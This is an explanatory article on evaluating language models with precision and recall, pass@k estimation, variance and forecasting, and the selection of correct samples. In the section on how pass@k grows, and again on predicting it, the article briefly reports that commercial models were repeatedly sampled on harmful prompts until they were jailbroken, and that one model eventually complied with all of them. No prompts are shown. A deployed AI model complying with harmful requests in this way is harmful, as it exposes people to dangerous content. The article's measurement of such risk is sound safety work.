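# Precision and recall for language models: pass@k and sample diversity as proxies for fidelity and coverage

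## Fidelity and coverage of a generative model

Precision, or fidelity, is the share of a language model's outputs that are acceptable. Recall, or coverage, is the share of acceptable outputs that the model can produce. Both terms come from information retrieval and classification. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) adapted them to generative models, which produce new images or text rather than labels. The single scores used at the time could be nearly the same for a model that drew a few digits well and a model that drew all ten badly.

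A model can have high fidelity but poor coverage, or the reverse. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an extreme case of the first, a model that only outputs "I am a language model". This model is useless even though it never makes anything up.

Fidelity and coverage are both hard to observe. When software can check an answer, as in programming, researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the check. Stories and essays have no such check, so researchers compare a batch of outputs with human writing or measure how much the outputs differ from one another. Whether these proxies track precision and recall depends on how those terms are defined for a probability distribution.

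### A language model as a distribution

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. To generate an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

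Q(x) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · Q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

For a fixed prompt, then, the model amounts to a distribution Q over all possible outputs, and each answer is one sample from Q.

The network computes a score zᵢ for each token i, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The exponential of a finite number is above zero, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero.

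Temperature, t, changes these probabilities during sampling by raising each one to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add up to one. At t = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, the distribution sharpens, and near zero the most likely token is almost always chosen. Above 1, the distribution flattens towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

### From classifiers to distributions

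If a spam filter flags ten messages in a mailbox that contains forty spam messages, and eight of the ten are spam, its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/40. A generative model has no fixed set of items to search, so its precision and recall have to be defined with probabilities instead of counts.

Let D be the reference distribution, the one that the model ought to match, and let the support of a distribution, written Supp, be the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, use these definitions:

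precision = Q(Supp D)  
recall = D(Supp Q)

Precision is the probability that a random output of the model lies in the support of the reference, and recall is the probability that a random draw from the reference lies in the support of the model.

In a graph-colouring puzzle, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show one with six valid answers in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards every output that an automatic verifier accepts. The model's accuracy rose while one colouring came to dominate its correct answers.

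In a simple example, D gives each of the six valid colourings, A to F, a probability of 1/6. The model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2, and spends the remaining 0.2 on two invalid colourings, 0.1 each. Its precision is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Its recall is 2/6, or about 0.33, because the model never produces the other four valid colourings.

A model in this condition shows mode collapse, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a few of the outputs it could give. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators that tended to produce the same few kinds of picture. In language models, one cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) report in *LLM Probability Concentration* that this training concentrates probability sharply, and suggest this is a reason assistant models'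 outputs often change little when the sampling settings change.

### Why support fails for language models

The puzzle model above gave C to F a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax model cannot do. A more realistic version gives A 0.6, B 0.196, each of C to F 0.001, and the two invalid colourings 0.1 each as before. Precision is still 0.8, but recall rises from 0.33 to 1 because every valid colouring is now in the support. A user would still need about a thousand samples on average to see any particular one of C to F.

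Sampling directly from a softmax can in principle produce any string up to the length limit, so support recall is 1 on every task, whatever the model has learned. In practice, though, when d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on Python problems with several hundred valid answers on average, they found between one and four distinct ones per problem.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that temperature cannot help here. A positive probability raised to the power 1/t is still positive, so the support is the same at every temperature t above zero, though the probabilities within it change. If each colouring in the puzzle were a single token, a temperature of 2 would raise the probability of each neglected answer from 0.001 to 0.016 and cut the valid share from 0.80 to 0.68. Support precision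 would fall with the valid share, while support recall would stay at 1.

Truncation changes the support by setting the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. It keeps only a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, or only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.9 (nucleus sampling). Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain why this improves text. They prove that if a model never underestimates the log-probability of a token by more than δ, then dropping every token with probability below 1 − exp(−δ) removes all the tokens that the true distribution rules out. The cut also removes some tokens that the true distribution allows.

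That second effect is large. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles through five open models and counted how often truncation would have excluded the writer's own next token. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens excluded about 18% of them, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 excluded about 8%. If exclusions were independent, a 100-token passage would have no excluded tokens at the 8% rate about once in four thousand times. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that they are not independent, so the true figure differs. Still, support recall for whole passages can change from 1 to near 0 depending on the decoding rule, and neither value reveals much about the model.

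Learning theory uses the support definition. Kalavasis and colleagues study a learner that receives examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings. The learner is consistent if its support ends up inside the set of valid unseen strings, and has breadth if its support contains all of them. They prove that for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models that includes next-token predictors cannot have both when it learns from valid examples alone. Both become possible if the learner also receives invalid examples labelled as such. By these definitions, an untruncated softmax model always has breadth and is never consistent, however little probability it gives to invalid strings. A useful measure for real models must therefore depend on how much probability they give to different strings.

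### The precision-recall curve

Sajjadi and colleagues had defined precision and recall by comparing the probabilities under D and Q a year before the support-based version appeared. If D and Q both allow an output but Q gives it far more probability, the excess could count as a loss of precision, because the model produces too much of that output, or as a loss of recall, because that probability is missing from other outputs. They describe the whole range of ways to divide the excess between the two.

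Formally, Q has precision α at recall β if some common distribution μ makes up a share β of D and a share α of Q:

D = β μ + (1 − β) ν_D  
Q = α μ + (1 − α) ν_Q

Here ν_D is the part of the reference that the model misses, and ν_Q is the part of the model's output that counts as noise. Different choices of μ give different pairs. The best attainable pairs form a curve, which a positive number λ traces out:

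α(λ) = Σₓ min( λ D(x), Q(x) )  
β(λ) = Σₓ min( D(x), Q(x)/λ ) = α(λ)/λ

With a large λ, the term λD(x) exceeds Q(x) wherever D is positive, so α is the model's total probability on acceptable outputs, which is the support precision. As λ shrinks towards zero, β rises to the support recall. The two ends of the curve therefore give the old definition's precision and recall. At λ = 1, α and β both equal one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

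In the puzzle, λ = 1 means comparing each colouring's probability under the model with 1/6 and keeping the smaller number. A and B contribute 0.167 each, C to F contribute 0.001 each, and the invalid colourings contribute nothing because their probability under D is zero. Precision and recall both equal the sum, 0.337. At λ = 0.1, we compare each probability with 1/60 instead. A and B now contribute 0.0167 each and C to F still contribute 0.001 each, so precision is 0.037 and recall is ten times that, 0.373.

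These numbers are easier to interpret when compared with those of a second model that also answers correctly 80% of the time but spreads that 0.8 probability evenly over the six colourings.

| | Support precision, recall | λ = 4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model (mostly A) | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.04, 0.37 |
| Even model | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.10, 1.00 |

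*Each cell gives precision first, then recall.*

The support definition gives both models the same scores. The curve separates them once λ falls to 1, where the narrow model scores close to the one third it had before the softmax gave a little probability to C through F. Its recall reaches 1 only when λ falls to 0.006, where its precision is also 0.006.

All points on this curve describe the same model, unlike those on the precision-recall curve of a classifier such as a spam filter, where each threshold gives a different filter. Changing the temperature alters Q and so produces a new curve.

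Kynkäänniemi and colleagues knew of the curve but preferred its two end points. They argued that a curve leaves open which point to report, and that the method Sajjadi and colleagues used to estimate it from samples failed in practice. Of four versions of a face generator, the method gave the lowest precision to the one that made high-quality but very similar faces. This second objection applies to the estimator, which sorts real and generated images into shared clusters, and not to the definition of the curve. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) argue against the end points in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, because both can equal 1 for entirely different distributions that share a support. In theory, this objection is decisive for language models, since the recall end of an untruncated model's curve is always 1. Researchers still use the end points in practice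 because they estimate supports from the nearest neighbours of a finite set of samples, so strings that don't appear in the samples don't affect the estimate.

### Coverage is not diversity

Diversity is how much a model's samples differ from one another, whether or not any of them is acceptable. It is easy to measure because it needs no reference distribution, but it is also easy to mistake for coverage. A program that strings together random words produces very diverse samples but, for any practical number of them, covers nothing. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that such a program gets a perfect score on Self-BLEU, a diversity metric that counts the word sequences each sample shares with the rest.

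Low diversity can also be correct. A sum has one answer, and a perfect model gives it every time. Diagnosing mode collapse therefore requires a standard for how much diversity there should be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the target population as that standard. They divide the probability that two independent samples from the model match by the same probability for the target population. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite, over-dispersion. On opinion surveys, three of their four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they used a looser measure of similarity instead of exact matches, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64.

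Even this ratio measures diversity, not coverage. In the puzzle, two draws from D coincide with probability 1/6. The narrow model's ratio is about 2.5, which indicates a clear collapse. The even model's ratio is 0.76, so it counts as more varied than the reference, but the extra variety comes from its wrong answers.

### Two references

Everything above takes D as given, and researchers choose it in one of two ways.

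One choice for D is the distribution of human writing, represented by a collection of stories or web pages. Le Bronnec and colleagues evaluate models against such collections. Finlayson and colleagues concede that it is unclear what the "true" distribution of language would be, and use the source of internet text as a surrogate.

The other choice is the set of all correct answers, which suits code and proofs because a verifier can decide membership. A set has no weights, though, and recall needs them. The puzzle used equal weights. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the base model, the model as it stood before the training under study, delete its incorrect outputs and rescale what is left:

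D(x) ∝ Q_base(x) · v(x), where v(x) is 1 if the verifier accepts x and 0 otherwise.

The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Suppose the base model's correct answers split 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.05 for each of the other four. A model that can give only A and B then has a support recall of 0.8 when answers are weighted by the filtered base model, compared with 0.33 under equal weights. Filtering gives more credit for keeping the answers the base model gave most often, while equal weights give the same credit for every correct answer.

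Papers also use the word "coverage" in different senses. Kruszewski and colleagues use it for the chance of getting at least one correct answer from a large number of samples, so a model that reliably gives the same correct answer has full coverage. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) uses it for the total probability a model assigns to valid answers, which is fidelity in the sense used here.

The choice of reference can also change how a single output is counted. A correct program in a style no person would write counts towards precision if D is the set of correct answers and against it if D is human code. A program with a typical human bug counts against precision in the first case and towards it in the second.

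## Pass@k: definition, estimation and growth with k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples passes an automatic check. Researchers report it as an average over the problems in a benchmark.

Most evaluations of code models use the version of pass@k from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues ran the tests instead, because a correct program can look quite different from the reference, and they found that wrong programs often matched the reference better than correct ones.

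Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced Codex, credit pass@k to Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), whose paper *SPoC* translated pseudocode into working programs. The likeliest translation worked 25.6% of the time, and a search that could compile up to 100 candidates worked 44.7% of the time. Codex gained more from repeated sampling. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each and 77.5% with at least one correct program in 100 samples.

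### The formula

Let p be the chance that one sample solves a given problem. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over problems gives

pass@k = E[ 1 − (1 − p)^k ]

where E is the expectation over the problems in the benchmark. At k = 1 this is the average of p, the ordinary accuracy.

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that a single Codex sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark of only these three problems would have the following pass@k scores.

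| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| p = 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| p = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Pass@k (average) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The easy problem stops contributing to the growth of pass@k after the first few samples, and the middle one stops by k = 100. Any growth after that comes from the hard problem.

Pass@k must be computed for each problem before averaging. Putting the average p of 0.36 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.99 at k = 10, far above the true 0.63. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that this shortcut overstates pass@k for k above 1 unless every problem has the same p. The error grows as p varies more across problems.

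The formula also requires the attempts to be independent. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that it does not apply when a later attempt uses the results of an earlier one, such as when a model repairs a program after reading its error messages. Independence describes plain repeated sampling well. Bay and Yearick measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem in public logs and found it close to zero.

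### Estimating pass@k from samples

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. The obvious method is to draw exactly k samples for each problem and record whether any of them passed. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c samples that pass, and compute for each problem

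1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(n, k) counts every group of k that one could pick from the n samples, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. The result is the share of groups with at least one success. If fewer than k samples failed, no group consists entirely of failures and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value. Each group of k samples consists of k independent attempts, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of all-failure groups is an average over many such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap, which makes the average noisier but does not change its expected value.

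Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by summing over the possible values i of the count c, which follows a binomial distribution:

E[ C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]  
= Σᵢ [ C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) ] · C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ  
= (1 − p)^k · Σᵢ C(n − k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ  
= (1 − p)^k

The sum in the third line runs over every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1.

Estimating p as c/n and substituting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k tends to underestimate pass@k. If 2 of 10 samples pass and k is 5, the unbiased estimator gives 1 − 56/252 = 0.778, while the plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. The plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing k samples from the n with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice, leaving fewer distinct samples that could include a success.

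The plug-in formula's bias may not show in a single evaluation. If the true p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672. The plug-in formula gives exactly this value when 2 of 10 samples pass, but the count varies between evaluations. In about one evaluation in nine, no sample passes and both formulas give 0. Averaged over repeated evaluations, the plug-in formula gives 0.594 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.672.

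The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve only because someone sampled it more often. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k. They used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

### Noise and intervals

The unbiased estimator becomes very noisy as k approaches n. At k = n the only group is the whole set of samples, so the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise. Kazdan and colleagues give the variance in this case as (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ, compared with p(1 − p)/n for pass@1.

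Take a problem with p = 0.05, whose true pass@10 is 0.40. With 10 samples the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.49, almost the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. With 200 samples the standard deviation falls to about 0.10. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an exact formula for any k up to n:

Var = Σᵣ [ C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) ] · [ (1 − p)²ᵏ⁻ʳ − (1 − p)²ᵏ ], for r from 1 to k

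The fraction is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k samples share exactly r samples. When k is close to n, any two groups share nearly all their samples, so averaging over groups removes little noise.

A confidence interval for the benchmark score has to account for variation between the model's samples and for differences in difficulty between problems, since another set of similar problems would give another score. The simplest sound method is to compute the estimate for each of the M problems, then divide the standard deviation of those M estimates by √M to get the standard error. The average estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval for the model's score on problems of this kind. A common mistake is to treat all n × M samples as independent.

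Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake of pooling attempts across tasks when estimating pass@1. They drew 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and made 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073 when attempts were grouped by task and 0.025 when all 400 were pooled. The correct interval is 0.34 to 0.63. The pooled interval, 0.43 to 0.53, would make many differences between models look real.

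More attempts per task cannot fix this. Bay and Yearick borrow a result from survey statistics, where people from one household resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of strangers. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task, picked at random from the benchmark, then n attempts at one task give as much information about average performance as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) single attempts at different tasks, which never exceeds 1/ρ. The correlation arises because tasks differ in difficulty, even if the attempts at each task are independent. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1/3, so even unlimited attempts at one task give no more information than single attempts at three tasks.

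When the question concerns only the problems in the benchmark, variation between problems does not contribute to the error, and only sampling noise remains. This noise was 0.020 in the simulation, and more attempts can make it arbitrarily small. Researchers usually estimate it by substituting c/n for p in the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this gives an estimated error of zero whenever c is 0 or n, though 20 failures in a row do not show that a problem is impossible.

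Two models are easier to compare when tested on the same problems, because subtracting their scores cancels much of the variation in difficulty. On 104 banking customer-support tasks, Milletarì and Kundu measured pass rates of 0.479 and 0.624 for a model before and after reinforcement learning. The standard errors of the two rates were 0.030 and 0.034, but the standard error of their difference was only 0.012.

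### How pass@k grows

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave the early evidence on large k in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They also made up to 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from GitHub projects. They use "coverage" to mean pass@k, much as Kruszewski and colleagues do.

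Pass@k rose smoothly over several orders of magnitude of k. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system. Small models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming, and Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. However, the eight Pythia models solved no competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, which Brown and colleagues attributed to the small amount of code in their training data.

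They found that a power law often fitted the curves:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the task. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − pass@k. So the failure rate shrinks by the same factor each time k doubles. With b = 0.5, it takes four times as many samples to halve the failures.

This is odd, because the failure rate on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. For p = 0.5, it halves with every extra sample. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They first confirmed that the failure rate falls exponentially on individual problems, using 128 competition mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts on which earlier researchers had repeatedly tried to jailbreak commercial models. The power law appears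 only in the average over problems, and it comes from how p varies across them.

The simplest case is a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is a power law with b = 1. After k samples the model has very probably solved every problem whose p is well above 1/k, and the failures that remain come mostly from problems with p around 1/k or below. With an even spread, the share of such problems is itself proportional to 1/k.

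Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems behaves like C · p^(b − 1), for some constant C. Then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a fixed number for any given b. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a power law in k implies this shape near zero. A small b means that many problems have a tiny chance of success, which makes the curve flatten. The theorem also explains an exception. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave in to every one of the harmful prompts within the sampling budget, so it had no group of nearly impossible prompts, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

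A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so the power law can only hold over a limited range of k. As k grows, the hardest problem comes to account for nearly all the failures, and the failure rate then falls exponentially, or levels off if some problems have p = 0. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability would solve every problem. A pass@k figure is therefore informative only when k is given.

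### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples

Measuring pass@k directly at k = 1,000 takes at least a thousand samples per problem. Developers want to predict it from far fewer samples, but estimators such as Chen and colleagues' are undefined when k is larger than n, the number of samples per problem. These predictions matter for safety as well as capability, because a jailbreak that works once in ten thousand attempts will still work for someone if millions of people use the model.

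The usual approach was to estimate pass@k for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through the points. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may not hold, or may appear only at values of k that nobody has measured. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

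They model the spread of difficulty instead. They assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, and then compute

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large k the failure rate falls as k^(−α), in line with the theorem above. They also change where the samples go. The next sample always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because problems that a model solves easily reveal nothing about large k.

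Kazdan and colleagues tested this on three sets of problems and prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts each, using between 1 and 100 samples per problem to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their forecasts were the closest to the recorded values across models and datasets. In their simulations, the mean squared error at k = 1,000 was 0.000006 from only 256 samples over 64 problems, compared with 0.03 for an earlier method that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. But they drew the simulated difficulties from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the simulations show only that the method works when its assumption is true.

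Singh and Singh (2026) examine the assumption in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Suppose a model solves each problem on one benchmark with probability 0.5, while on another it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one sample per problem, it gets about half the answers right on both benchmarks, however many problems there are. Yet pass@2 is 0.75 on the first benchmark and 0.5 on the second.

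The same is true for any number of samples. With n samples per problem, the success counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Pass@k depends on the averages up to that of p^k, because expanding (1 − p)^k gives powers up to p^k. The data therefore fix pass@k for k up to n, but in general leave a range of possible values for larger k. Adding problems makes the known averages more precise but doesn't supply the missing ones.

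Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' recorded samples to test how precisely 16 samples per problem could determine the failure rate at k = 1,000, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. The highest failure rate that fitted the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the benchmark. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to about 3% for competition mathematics and almost to a single value for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

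On GSM8K, the beta fit understated the failures that remained at k = 1,000 by a factor of at least 85. Nearly all of these failures came from one problem that the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. A smooth curve fitted to the data gives almost no weight to a success rate that low, because the model had solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. On the other three combinations of model and benchmark, the forecasts were 4.5% to 29% above the top of the range that Singh and Singh considered plausible.

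They allow forecasting but ask researchers to separate direct estimates from forecasts that depend on a model of difficulty, and they offer an interval that needs no such model. Let a and b be the ends of an exact 95% interval for the share of problems with no success in n samples. For any k larger than n, the failure rate lies between a^(k/n) and b. The upper limit holds because failure cannot increase with more attempts. If a model fails 20 of 100 problems in all 16 samples, the interval for that share is 0.127 to 0.292, so pass@32 lies between 0.71 and 0.98. The range is already wide when k doubles, so a prediction at k = 1,000 from a handful of samples depends heavily on the assumed curve.

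### Finding the correct sample

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, so the score reflects what a user would get only if something can pick out a correct sample. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs. Tests can do it for code, but they can be wrong, and a developer with a new bug usually has no test for the fix yet. For most other tasks, software has to choose an answer without knowing which one is right.

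The share of problems solved for the user equals pass@k times the chance that the selection method picks a correct sample when there is one. Chen and colleagues selected the Codex-S sample with the highest average log-probability per token. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers. The table uses whichever of their methods improved most as k grew.

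| Model and task | k | Pass@k | Selected answer correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, HumanEval | 100 | 77.5% | 44.5% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% | 0.42 |

On MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, drawing 100 times as many samples raised pass@k by almost 16 percentage points but improved the accuracy of the selected answers by less than one point.

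Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving with more samples. The winner of the vote converges to the answer the model gives most often, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct, usually within a few dozen samples. Suppose that on one problem a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. As the number of samples grows, pass@k approaches 1, but the accuracy of the vote falls from 0.3 with one sample towards 0.

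A trained selector can do better than majority voting, though often not by much. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), such a selector recovered 28.86% of the gap between majority voting and pass@16 on one set of hard geometry problems and 12.54% on another. Replacing the model that wrote the answers with a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B, raised pass@16 by 2.80 percentage points. Selected accuracy rose by 0.58 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero, so the gain in pass@16 might not give users better answers.

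Selectors can also lower accuracy. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested a language model as a selector of plans for sequences of software tool calls. The model had the tool specifications and chose among the three most common plans. In the 181 cases where the majority was wrong but one of the three plans was correct, it picked correctly 90 times, compared with 66 expected by chance. But it also replaced 175 correct majority choices with wrong ones, a net loss of 85 correct plans. The majority was right far more often than wrong, so even a fairly low rate of mistaken overrides outweighed the corrections.

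*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) compares methods for selecting among candidate fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub bugs that human reviewers had screened. With eight candidates per bug, comparing them in pairs closed most of the gap to pass@8 that simple rules had left. Scoring each candidate separately levelled off sooner as the number of candidates grew. With the same candidates, and so the same pass@k, pairwise comparison solved more bugs when the model making the comparisons could also read the surrounding code.

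## Pass@1 as a measure of precision

Verine and colleagues proposed pass@1, the average chance that a single sample passes the check, as the measure of precision on programming tasks. For recall, they used the gain from pass@1 to pass@100. They applied pass@1 to MathQA-Python, a set of simple Python exercises, and to 165 competition problems from CodeContests. They argued that pass@1 measures the share of a model's outputs that are correct. This is exactly true for a single problem under two assumptions.

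### The identity

Suppose that the reference D gives some probability to every correct program and none to any incorrect one, so that Supp D is the set of correct programs. Suppose also that the verifier never makes a mistake, so that v(x) is 1 for every program in that set and 0 for every other program. Then

Q(Supp D) = Σₓ Q(x) · v(x) = p

where p is the chance that one sample solves the problem. Precision in the support sense and the expected pass rate of one sample are therefore the same number, and the share of n samples that pass is an unbiased estimate of it.

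The identity doesn't depend on how D divides its probability among the correct programs. This makes precision easier to measure than recall, which does depend on those probabilities. It also means that pass@1, like support precision, cannot distinguish the narrow model from the even one in the colouring puzzle.

### Which problems and which reference

A benchmark's pass@1 gives every problem the same weight, so it is the model's precision on a problem drawn at random from the benchmark. Users may bring a different mix of problems. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested language models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The model talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools, and a program then checks the resulting database. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, 66.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 65.4%.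 On travel and hotel bookings alone, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.1%, so a hotel chain would have reason to prefer GPT-5.4 despite its lower overall score.

Duplicates can also distort the weights. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) audited a code-review benchmark with 533 pairs of programs from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The pairs covered only 91 exercises, and eight faulty reference programs accounted for 46 pairs.

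Whether pass@1 measures precision depends on the choice of reference distribution. Suppose that 70% of the programs people write for some problem are correct, and that a model reproduces the distribution of human programs perfectly. Its precision against human code is 1, but its pass@1 is 0.7, because it also reproduces the incorrect programs.

Verine and colleagues use the term "precision" with both kinds of reference. For short stories, precision is the share of generated texts that lie close to human-written ones in a numerical representation of the text. Their instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B had a precision of 83.3% on stories and 8.8% on MathQA-Python. These figures can't be compared, because a story can count toward precision by resembling human stories even if it isn't good, while a program has to run correctly.

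### Temperature and greedy decoding

The Q in the identity is the distribution that the software samples from, so pass@1 changes with the temperature. In the colouring puzzle, raising the temperature lowers the narrow model's pass@1, while a temperature near zero brings it close to 1 because the most likely colouring is valid. A pass@1 figure is therefore incomplete without its sampling settings.

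Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so produces one fixed output per problem. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 from a single greedy sample. The result for each problem is then 0 or 1. If a model gives the right one-token answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, its pass@1 at a temperature of 1 is 0.3, but its greedy score is 0. The greedy score is still a precision, but of a distribution that puts all its probability on a single output. Further greedy samples would be identical, so pass@k would equal pass@1 for every k.

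### When the tests are wrong

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let f be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong sample (a false positive) and g the chance that it rejects a correct one (a false negative). The measured pass@1 on a problem is then

p · (1 − g) + (1 − p) · f

False positives were the first of these errors to attract attention, because the early benchmarks had few tests. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) raised this to 764 with a system called EvalPlus, which prompts ChatGPT for inputs likely to expose errors, alters these automatically to make many more, and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. One program that had passed the original tests was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists, but its last step converted the result to a set, which loses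 the order. Among 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. The ranking also changed, with two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beating ChatGPT only on the new tests.

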